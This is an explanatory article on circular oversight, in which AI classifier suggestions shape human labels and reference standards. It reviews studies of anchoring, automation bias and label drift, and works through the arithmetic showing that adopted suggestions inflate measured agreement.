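# Circular oversight: when AI classifier outputs come to define human concepts

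## What does it mean for a classifier to define a concept?

A classifier assigns items to categories, such as comments to "toxic" or "acceptable", or X-rays to "diseased" or "healthy". People usually check a classifier by labelling the same items themselves and counting how often their labels match its outputs. This check relies on the often unstated assumption that people chose their labels without the classifier's help. When the classifier's outputs have shaped the labels, or the definition the labellers use, the oversight becomes circular because people are comparing the classifier partly with itself.

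Suppose a website's moderators mark comments as toxic or acceptable, and engineers train a classifier on those marks. Later, moderators see the classifier's score beside each comment before they decide, and the engineers use their decisions to test the next version. A person still judges every comment, but the test is easier for the new version than it was for the old one because the moderators had seen the old version's scores.

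*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma et al., 2022) describes a Google tool in which moderators mark the parts of a video that break a policy, models learn from the marks, and the tool then shows moderators the models' predictions as "hints". Labels made with the hints on screen go back into training. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a model's outputs affect the data later used to train or test it. Because the hints could influence the labels, the Google team measured the models' improvement on labels that moderators had produced without them. Moderators accepted only 35% of the hints, and 56% of the violations they submitted overlapped with no hint. People in such a loop therefore need not copy the model, and how much they do is an empirical question.

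### Labels, standards and constructs

Most classifiers compute a score and put an item in the category if its score is above a cut-off, which somebody has to choose. Deodhar and colleagues chose the cut-off that caught the most violations while keeping at least 40% of the hints correct, a minimum they set after user studies. With a higher minimum, the same model would have flagged less. A classifier's version of "graphic violence" therefore depends both on what the model learned and on the cut-off its owners chose.

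A label is the category that someone records for an item. It is a blind label if that person has not seen the classifier's output for the item, and an assisted label if they have. The reference standard, which engineers often call "ground truth", is the set of labels or outcomes that evaluators treat as correct. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as "the best available method" for establishing whether a patient has a condition. The definition requires that the standard not use the result of the test being evaluated. The guidance also states that opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method counts as best. A reference standard is therefore an agreement between people, which can change.

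A classifier's label is meant to capture a construct, such as toxicity, sepsis or creditworthiness. Most constructs are not directly observable, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows two tests for measuring them from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same answer on repetition or across raters. It is valid if it measures the intended construct. The paper cites a New York teacher whom a scoring model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is a clear failure of reliability. Failures of validity are harder to notice. Some US health programmes chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care, as a stand-in for their need. Costs can be counted consistently, but Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, so the models passed many of them over.

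### Three measures of agreement

Suppose moderators and a classifier each judge the same 1,000 comments, with these results:

| | Moderators: toxic | Moderators: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: toxic** | 75 | 75 |
| **Classifier: acceptable** | 25 | 825 |

Percentage agreement is the share of comments on which the classifier and the moderators give the same answer. Here it is 75 plus 825 out of 1,000, or 90%. A classifier that passed every comment would also score 90%, because the moderators found 900 of the comments acceptable.

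Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Here the moderators call 10% of comments toxic and the classifier 15%. Two judges guessing at those rates would both answer "toxic" on 1.5% of comments and "acceptable" on 76.5%, so Pe is 0.78 and kappa is 0.12 / 0.22, or about 0.55. The classifier that passes everything gets a kappa of zero. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. They reached 97% agreement on one item, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same.

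F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the classifier's flags that are correct by the standard, here 75 of 150, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the standard's toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 75 of 100, or 0.75. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning* gives the formula for F1 as 2 × P × R / (P + R), which comes to 0.6 here. The 825 easy comments don't affect F1.

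All three numbers stay the same if the moderators and the classifier change places in the table. The evaluator, not the arithmetic, decides which side counts as right by naming it the standard. This is why the FDA warns that agreement is not a measure of "correctness", since two tests can agree and both be wrong. Where no proper reference standard exists, the agency asks developers to report "percent agreement" and to avoid the words sensitivity and specificity, which imply that someone knows the truth.

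### What human labels catch

Human labels are still the main way to detect errors in most classifiers. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's language model Haiku rated about 1.25 million comments on news articles and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. Its agreement with the human labels was low, with a kappa of 0.25. Haiku flagged 65% of the comments that people had called toxic, but also 19% of those they had not, which implies that people had marked only about 8% of the comments as toxic. If the human raters had worked from Haiku's answers, much of this disagreement might not have appeared.

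The choice of standard can also change how much people appear to improve with a classifier's help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. The classifier was trained on a public repository of X-rays. Measured against that repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. A radiologist and two residents then graded the images without seeing the repository's labels or the classifier's answers. They judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. Measured against their grades for the remaining 27, the gain was only 2.4 percentage points, which chance could explain.

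A shared error is one plausible reason. If the repository and the classifier both label a diseased knee healthy, a student who agrees with the classifier is marked right and a student who spots the disease is marked wrong. But 27 images also give a weaker statistical test than 50, and the new readers were far from unanimous. Before they conferred, their kappa was 0.38 even on whether disease was present. The study shows that the conclusion depends on the standard, but not that the second standard was better.

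### Three routes into the standard

Outputs can influence the standard through exposure, when people see them and label accordingly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to tag quotations from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotations. When other annotators saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4, the count was 19. A researcher using the assisted labels would report that data mattered much more to these New Yorkers than a researcher using the unassisted labels would. Suggestions also increase agreement between annotators, which can make a project look more reliable without any evidence that it has become more valid.

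A classifier can also affect its labels by changing outcomes, even if nobody sees its scores while labelling. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, doctors give antibiotics, and the sepsis never comes. The record now shows a false alarm, though the patient may have developed sepsis without treatment. Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, some forecast will match the outcome it brings about. Accuracy is then possible but less reassuring, since a forecast can match the record perfectly because it helped cause the outcome. *When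 Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that influence is sometimes the whole purpose, as when doctors want a prediction of illness in order to prevent it.

Decisions also determine which outcomes anyone records. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a similar example from child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they chose to investigate. Outcomes recorded this way are called selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the consequence in terms of X, what is known about a case; Y, the outcome; and D = 1, a decision to let the case through. The developer wants P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given what is known, but a model trained on the records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the same chance among cases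 that somebody had already approved. In medicine, the problem has long been known as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when only some patients get the test that would settle their diagnosis. Once a classifier makes or steers the decision D, its past outputs determine which cases can later be used to test it.

In the remaining route, an institution rewrites a definition so that a machine can apply it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using the model to speed up the writing of "robust, unambiguous taxonomies" for content policies, and then to help label the data that trained the company's moderation classifiers. Staff kept oversight of quality and edge cases. Unambiguous rules are easier to apply evenly and to contest, but they tend to leave out the parts of a concept that relied on judgement and context. Labellers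 who follow the new wording faithfully will then agree with the machine more often. Blinding them to its outputs cannot prevent this, because the influence comes through the instructions.

### Imitation, influence and definition

The routes describe how a classifier's outputs come to define a concept, but not how far this has gone. A practical way to judge that is to look at what happens when a person and the classifier disagree.

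Under imitation, any departure from people's labels counts as the classifier's error, because people formed the concept and gave the labels without the classifier. The first classifier on the imaginary website was an example of imitation.

Once a model's output has influenced annotators, it is no longer clear what a disagreement between them and the model means, because their labels partly reflect the model's. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 applied a different concept of "Health Education & Support" from the blind annotators', and that with its assistance the concept being labelled moved closer to the model's. A model's output can also change the criteria people use. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading a language model's answers, five participants added new criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing criteria to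 fit the model's behaviour better. The study's term for this is criteria drift. Some of it is ordinary learning, since people often cannot put into words what they want until they have seen it done badly, and one participant valued the exercise for that reason. Changing a criterion to fit what the model happens to produce is harder to defend, but the finished labels don't show which of the two has happened.

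When a classifier defines a concept, a person who disagrees with its output is wrong, because the output is what the concept now means in practice. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) gives an example from advertising, where publishers and advertisers have used Google's models as the ground truth for judging how well their placements work. Such an arrangement can be legitimate, but comparing the outputs with human labels can no longer reveal errors. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) contrasts learned models with thermometers. Temperature has a meaning apart from any one thermometer, and instruments that work by different physics have to agree on it, whereas a learned model's training data and design choices determine what its output measures. Žliobaitė proposes a test of measurement stability, which trains several models by the same protocol and checks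 whether they give equivalent readings of the same observation wherever the quantity has not changed. If equally accurate models differ systematically, the protocol has not defined a single quantity. Even if the models agree, they could all be measuring the wrong thing.

### Label drift

Label drift here means a change over time in how people label the same kind of item, the kind of change that matters for circular oversight. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls this annotation drift and gives ordinary causes for it, such as staff turnover and vague instructions. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) instead uses "label drift" for a change in how often each label occurs, which can happen even when people label exactly as before.

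A person's concept can shift within an hour, even if its definition stays the same. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people nor paying them to be consistent stopped the shift. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. A classifier that automatically removes the worst comments also makes clear cases rarer in the human moderators' queue, so it could shift their idea of "toxic" without showing them a single score. The direction of the shift is uncertain, however. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with images of skin lesions,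 found only a weak, statistically insignificant effect of this kind when participants got no feedback. With feedback, rarity made them more conservative.

Two other changes can be mistaken for label drift. One is a real change in the world. *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment* (2020) found that attitudes to vaccines worsened during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a rise in "negative" labels over that period does not necessarily mean that the labellers had changed. The other is a deliberate revision of the definition, made by someone who can say when and why. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined such a revision to τ²-bench, a test of AI agents, whose maintainers had changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to 800 old results flipped 77 of them, in both directions, and reversed the order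 of two models. The maintainers had listed the fixes but had not warned that scores were no longer comparable. Outsiders could still rerun the old results and measure the difference because both sets of criteria were written down, whereas drift leaves no written record of the change.

The nearest substitute is to have people relabel a fixed sample of old items without seeing the scores. If only the world has changed, the old items should keep their old labels, and if somebody revised the definition, the changes should follow the new wording. Any other changes suggest drift or ordinary inconsistency between raters. But hiding the scores will not restore the concept people started with. In the skin-lesion study, participants who had been through a block of rare cases with feedback stayed more conservative in the next block, so people can carry a shifted concept into a blind session.

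## How far do AI suggestions change the labels people give?

Exposure to a classifier's suggestions is the easiest route of influence to measure. Researchers show the suggestions to some labellers but not others, then compare the labels. These experiments have found large shifts among crowdworkers, policy experts and radiologists, although some very experienced labellers were hardly affected.

Two biases may explain why AI suggestions change the labels people give. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to research on aviation. A classifier's suggestion can trigger both biases at once, and most experiments do not separate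 them.

### Crowdworkers and policy experts

Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" nearly five times as often with GPT-4's help. They recruited 350 crowdworkers, who made about 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from the New York conversations, with 20 possible tags. In each condition, five people tagged each quotation, and a tag normally counted if at least three of them applied it. Control annotators saw only the quotation. Others saw GPT-4's tags listed beneath it, either labeled "Suggested tags" or with a note that the tags came from AI. The remaining group saw the possible tags with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

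The table gives the share of GPT-4's tags that the annotators also applied. The ranges cover the different ways of showing suggestions.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Some of this overlap would have occurred without the suggestions, because a majority of unassisted annotators already agreed with 40% of GPT-4's tags. The adoption rate, which is the share of items on which a person adopts the classifier's output instead of judging independently, must therefore be lower than the overlap. A rough estimate of this rate comes from the 60% of tags that an unassisted majority did not apply. About 70% to 80% of those tags gained a majority when annotators saw the suggestions, assuming that no other tag lost one. Annotators found the suggestions about equally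 helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. Highlighting the tags in advance produced the most unanimity, with all five annotators agreeing on 38% of GPT-4's tags.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues scored its answers against the unassisted labels, and 0.79 when they scored the same answers against the assisted labels. For the open model Llama 3.1, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The increase tended to be largest for tags on which people and GPT-4 had agreed least, so the assisted labels hid disagreement mostly where it was greatest. For "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while for "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where agreement was already high, it stayed at 0.81.

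The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though the assisted groups also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators felt more confident and reported a better understanding of the community whose conversations they had read, but they did no better than the control group on built-in comprehension checks.

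The experiment cannot show how much of the influence it measured was harmful. Unassisted annotators showed only low to moderate agreement, so the control labels are a noisy standard. GPT-4 may sometimes have suggested a tag that people had overlooked. Crowdworkers with no tie to the community may also be easier to sway than specialists.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found a similar shift among four experts in international policy. The experts read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and assigned each paragraph topics from a list of 20. Each expert labeled one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Unlike the crowdworkers, they also worked faster with suggestions, going from 96 words a minute to 225. The size of the effect is uncertain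 because only four experts took part, and different experts labeled each transcript with and without suggestions. But agreement was higher with suggestions on all four transcripts.

Before assigning topics, the same experts drew up the list of topics, and GPT-4 influenced that too. Two of them started from a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had produced, and two started without a list. The pair with GPT-4's list mostly grouped or deleted its entries and finished with 12 topics. The other pair finished with 27. All four then agreed on a final 20, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of these five was "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts adamantly defended and which covered about 6% of the material. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, that topic might never have become a label, and comparing people's labels with GPT-4's would not have shown that it was missing.

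### Which errors reviewers miss

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers, whereas tagging conversations leaves room for interpretation. Its 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so that they could plant errors like those that language models had made on the same task.

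Reviewers caught 82% of errors involving a wrong digit and about 77% of those involving the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's rules about what counted as a valid figure. All the reviewers saw suggestions, so the study cannot show how many of these misses the suggestions caused. Some may have occurred because the rules were hard. But a reviewer who corrects digits and overlooks misapplied rules will tend to approve whatever definition of a valid figure the machine uses, even while often correcting its other errors.

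Attitudes to AI mattered more than incentives. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those less favourable to AI were more accurate. They rejected more correct suggestions but accepted fewer wrong ones. This is a correlation, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions wrong.

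Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree with a suggestion. Some participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right value. The extra step led people to reject fewer suggestions and miss more errors, but their overall accuracy did not fall because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a model that controlled for participants' characteristics. The number of corrections people make is therefore a poor measure of how well they are reviewing.

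### Trained clinicians

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

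Those figures compare good advice with bad advice. Part of the gap may come from good advice improving readers' performance, so the gap may overstate the harm of bad advice compared with no advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time both with and without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the difference between the two studies' experts may be partly due to chance.

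An AI that wrongly clears an image can also lead readers to miss cancers. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71%, but 39% when the AI had wrongly cleared the image. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked less at the cancers in those images. So some of the AI's influence comes from changing where readers look, before they weigh its opinion against their own.

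AI suggestions can make people more confident in a label without leading them to re-examine the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons for changing a rating were mixed, and included overlooked findings that the AI had highlighted, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

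The most informative clinical experiment on labels is in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen clinical research staff read notes on cancer patients and recorded side effects of immunotherapy, including how severe each was and whether the treating doctor attributed it to the drug. Everyone labeled some notes by hand and some with labels that a language-model system had already filled in, in random order. The researchers compared all the labels with a standard that expert annotators had prepared separately.

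The pre-filled labels cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242. Staff also agreed much more on the severity of current side effects. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. Accuracy on the severity grades rose only from 76.3% to 80.9%, a difference that chance could explain. If staff agree this closely but still get about a fifth of the grades wrong, they must share many of their errors, and a majority vote will not remove those.

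Other results were better for the system. Accuracy on whether the doctor blamed the drug for a current side effect rose from 84.1% to 93.3%, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of notes with all six current severity grades correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. Gallifant and colleagues think staff probably anchored on the system's suggestions, and say their study could not separate useful consistency from complacency. Comparison with the separate standard shows that, on severity, agreement improved far more than accuracy, while on the cause of the side effects accuracy clearly improved as well.

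### After the suggestions stop

AI suggestions can keep influencing people after they leave the screen, so collecting labels without showing suggestions may not be enough to avoid that influence. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using an invented disease. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and diagnosed each sample by which colour was more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong on those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

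In an online experiment with 199 people, those who saw the AI's advice misdiagnosed 35% of the 40/60 samples, against 6% of those who worked alone. Both groups then classified 25 more samples without advice. The people who had worked with the AI still got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% in the other group. They also leaned slightly towards the AI's error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer.

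In a further experiment, people who started with the AI made almost as many of its errors after it was removed (33%) as they did while using it (37%). Starting alone did not protect people either, as those participants misdiagnosed 7% of the 40/60 samples by themselves and 37% once they had the AI's suggestions. People made these errors even though about 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

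*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a more gradual drift. Fifty people glimpsed groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The labels were noisy, and leaning towards the more common answer improves a model's predictions when it cannot determine which answer is right. When the labels were accurate but had the same small bias, the network did not amplify it.

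New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When its answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that group, also became more often "sad". The share rose from 49.9% before they started working with the network to an average of 56.3% while they worked with it, and was 61.4% in the last block.

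In the same experiment, people who knowingly saw other people's answers did not become more biased. People who saw the network's answers labelled as human did become more biased, but less so than those who knew the answers came from AI. Human answers labelled as AI also had some effect. The bias therefore seems to have come from both the content of the answers and the belief that a machine produced them, which fits a mixture of ordinary learning and automation bias.

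Hiding a classifier's score from people doesn't guarantee that their labels are independent of it, because someone who has spent a month with the classifier may still apply its boundary. The laboratory evidence is limited, since the tasks were artificial, the effects appeared within one session and the participants had no professional concept to fall back on. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study that hints at the same effect in practice, in which clinicians' own decisions changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions. The clinicians may have guessed the model's criteria and adopted them without intending to.

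Using AI may also make people less skilled when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced it to help find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. The doctors may have become less practised at searching for adenomas, but the study does not suggest that their idea of what an adenoma is had changed. Even so, a colon with a missed adenoma is recorded as normal, and that error carries over when such records are later used as a reference standard.

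### When a filter changes what people see

Filtering can also shift a category, much as participants in a study by Levari and colleagues called more dots blue once blue dots had become rare. A natural explanation of this prevalence-induced concept change is that people compare each item with those they have seen recently instead of with a fixed boundary.

On the imaginary website, the direction of the shift would depend on what happens to flagged comments. Of the 1,000 comments in the earlier example, the classifier flagged 150, including 75 of the 100 that moderators considered toxic. If the site deletes the flagged comments automatically, moderators review only the other 850, of which 25 are toxic by the old standard. That is about 3%, down from 10%. Moderators who widen the category in response would start to label as toxic some remarks they used to accept. If the site instead sends them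 only the flagged comments, half of what they see is toxic, and the same tendency would lead them to narrow the category.

Radiology has a similar arrangement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes systems that sort mammograms by how likely cancer is, so a radiologist may read a list with far more cancers than usual. The radiologist may then change, without noticing, how suspicious an image must look before they flag it. It is unclear how strong the effect is outside the laboratory, because professionals have written criteria and people judging coloured dots do not.

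### When adopting suggestions improves labels

If a model is right more often than the person labelling, copying it will usually improve the labels, and someone who learns from a good model may judge better afterwards. Glickman and Sharot found that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgements. In the immunotherapy study, labels about the causes of side effects were also more accurate with AI suggestions.

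In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a model they had built to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences by searching the web. On 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had already judged, the model was right 87.7% of the time and an individual crowdworker 75.1%. A crowdworker who copied the model on a random half of the sentences would be expected to score the average of those two figures, 81.4%, which is slightly better than the 80.6% from a majority vote among several unassisted crowdworkers.

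The model's accuracy fell below its average on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority, so copying its answers would have made those labels worse. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the model's answer where it was confident and used the human majority elsewhere, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. This works only if the model's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy, as it was here, and if people's errors differ from the model's. AI assistance can make those errors more similar.

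A team also cannot assume that a model good at one task will be good at the next. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) found that GPT-4's labels were generally of high quality, but that the quality varied considerably between tasks, even within the same dataset. They recommend checking the model's labels against human labels for each task.

Testing the claim that a model is better than the labeller requires a standard that the model has not influenced. A company's emissions table is one such standard, and a careful separate reading of a patient's notes may be another. It is much less clear what would show that GPT-4 understands "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" better than New Yorkers do.

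### What reduces over-reliance

Warnings somewhat reduce the influence of AI suggestions. Vicente and Matute repeated their invented diagnosis task and told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others that it was correct 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but emphasising the errors made people less likely to follow bad advice and to carry the AI's bias into later unassisted work. A general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the carry-over, but people who received the warning and worked with the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

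Another approach is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance, probably because it makes people think the case through. It also leaves a record of the person's own answer. But the people who judged faces with the biased network always answered first, and their first answers still drifted. Answering first prevents the AI's suggestion on an item from influencing the person's initial label for that item, but it does little to reduce the influence of the hundreds of suggestions they have already seen.

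Changing what the AI shows people has given more promising results. In ten parallel experiments, Jain and colleagues gave crowdworkers different parts of the fact-checking model's output and measured their accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Some saw search results and quotations from web pages, without the model's reasoning or verdict. Others saw the reasoning and verdict too, and one group saw two opposing arguments. A control group worked without help.

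Evidence without a verdict was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the model's verdict was correct, people who saw only its evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the control group. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the control group, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the control group when it was wrong. The opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

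When people labeled the uncertain sentences with the help of evidence and the model labeled the rest, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, higher than in any arrangement without such help. But the people's labels were still assisted, because the model chose which pages and quotations they saw. A one-sided selection could steer them even if the model gave no verdict.

The benefit had disappeared by a later round, when the same pool of crowdworkers had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone. A team that tests its labelling screen only when it introduces it may therefore keep using a form of help that no longer benefits its labellers.

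## Why does a model look more accurate against labels it influenced?

When a person adopts a classifier's output as the label, the classifier matches that label whether or not it was right. This is how GPT-4's F1 could be so much higher against assisted labels in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. A short calculation shows how large the effect can get, and why an evaluator can't tell from a higher score whether the labels have improved or worsened.

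### The arithmetic of adoption

In a yes/no task, such as marking comments toxic or acceptable, let m be the probability that the model is right about a comment, h the probability that a person judging alone is right, and a the adoption rate. Assume the person's errors are independent of the model's, and that people are as likely to adopt a wrong output as a right one.

On a share a of the comments, the label is a copy of the model's output, so the two are certain to agree. On the rest, the person judges alone. The two then agree if both are right, which has probability mh, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − h), because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. This gives two formulas:

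Agreement = a + (1 − a)[mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

Label accuracy = am + (1 − a)h

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the moderators 90%. Out of 1,000 comments that the moderators label without seeing the model's output, both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 20, so they agree on 74%. If the moderators instead adopt the model's output on half the comments, they agree with it on all 500 of those and on 370 of the other 500, so agreement rises to 87%. But label accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, because the model is right on 400 of the 500 copied comments and the moderators are right on 450 of the 500 they judge themselves.

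If the model is right 95% of the time and the moderators 80%, the same change raises agreement from 77% to 88.5%, but label accuracy also rises, from 80% to 87.5%. Adoption raises agreement whenever the model and the moderators would otherwise have disagreed on anything, but it raises label accuracy only if m is greater than h. An evaluator who sees only the agreement figures cannot tell whether m is greater, and so cannot tell the two cases apart.

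Correcting for chance agreement does not fix this. If half the comments are toxic and errors are equally common in both directions, Cohen's kappa in the first case rises from 0.48 to 0.74 as the labels get worse. Choi and colleagues measured a similar rise among policy experts, from 0.44 to 0.72, but their task had 20 topics, so the comparison is rough.

Blind labels also misstate the model's accuracy. The 80% model scores only 74% against them because the evaluation counts most of the moderators' mistakes as model errors. At an adoption rate of about 23%, the two distortions cancel and the model scores 80%, so a contaminated test can also give the correct figure.

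### Why a better challenger can lose

The inflation is a bigger problem because it is unequal. Only the incumbent, the model whose outputs the labellers saw, gets the full benefit. Suppose a challenger is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of both the incumbent's and the moderators'. The table shows how the two models score as the moderators adopt more of the incumbent's outputs, with m at 80% and h at 90%.

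| Adoption rate | Label accuracy | Incumbent's score (80% accurate) | Challenger's score (85% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 74% | 78% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 50% | 85% | 87% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 97.4% | 71.7% |

Against blind labels, the better model scores four points higher than the incumbent. The two tie at an adoption rate of only about 12%, and at 50% the incumbent leads by 12.5 points. Even a perfect classifier would score just 85% against the labels at 50% adoption, because it would be marked wrong wherever a label was wrong. It would score lower than the incumbent, which gets a fifth of the comments wrong.

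The same effect can make an improved version of the old model score lower than the original. If engineers fix a quarter of the old model's errors and change nothing else, its true accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. But a corrected error counts as correct only if the comment's label is right, which requires the moderator to have judged the comment alone and correctly. The probability of this is (1 − a)h, where a is the adoption rate and h is the moderators' accuracy. With an adoption rate of 50% and moderators who are right 90% of the time, it is 0.45, so a correction is more likely to lower the score than raise it. The score falls from 87% to 86.5%, and a team that releases only higher-scoring versions would reject the new one. At the same moderator accuracy, corrections start to lower the score once the adoption rate passes about 44%.

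### Two labellers who agree

Project leaders often check labels by having two people label the same items. This check can also mislead if both people see the model's suggestions. Suppose each person is right on 90% of comments when judging alone, and the same model as before is right on 80%. Each person adopts the model's output on 90% of comments, independently of the other, and judges the rest alone. Both adopt the output on 81% of comments and always agree there. On 18%, one adopts it and the other judges alone, and they agree 74% of the time. On the last 1%, both judge alone and agree 82% of the time. Overall, they agree on about 95% of comments, though each is right on only 81%. Without the suggestions, they would have agreed on 82% and each been right on 90%.

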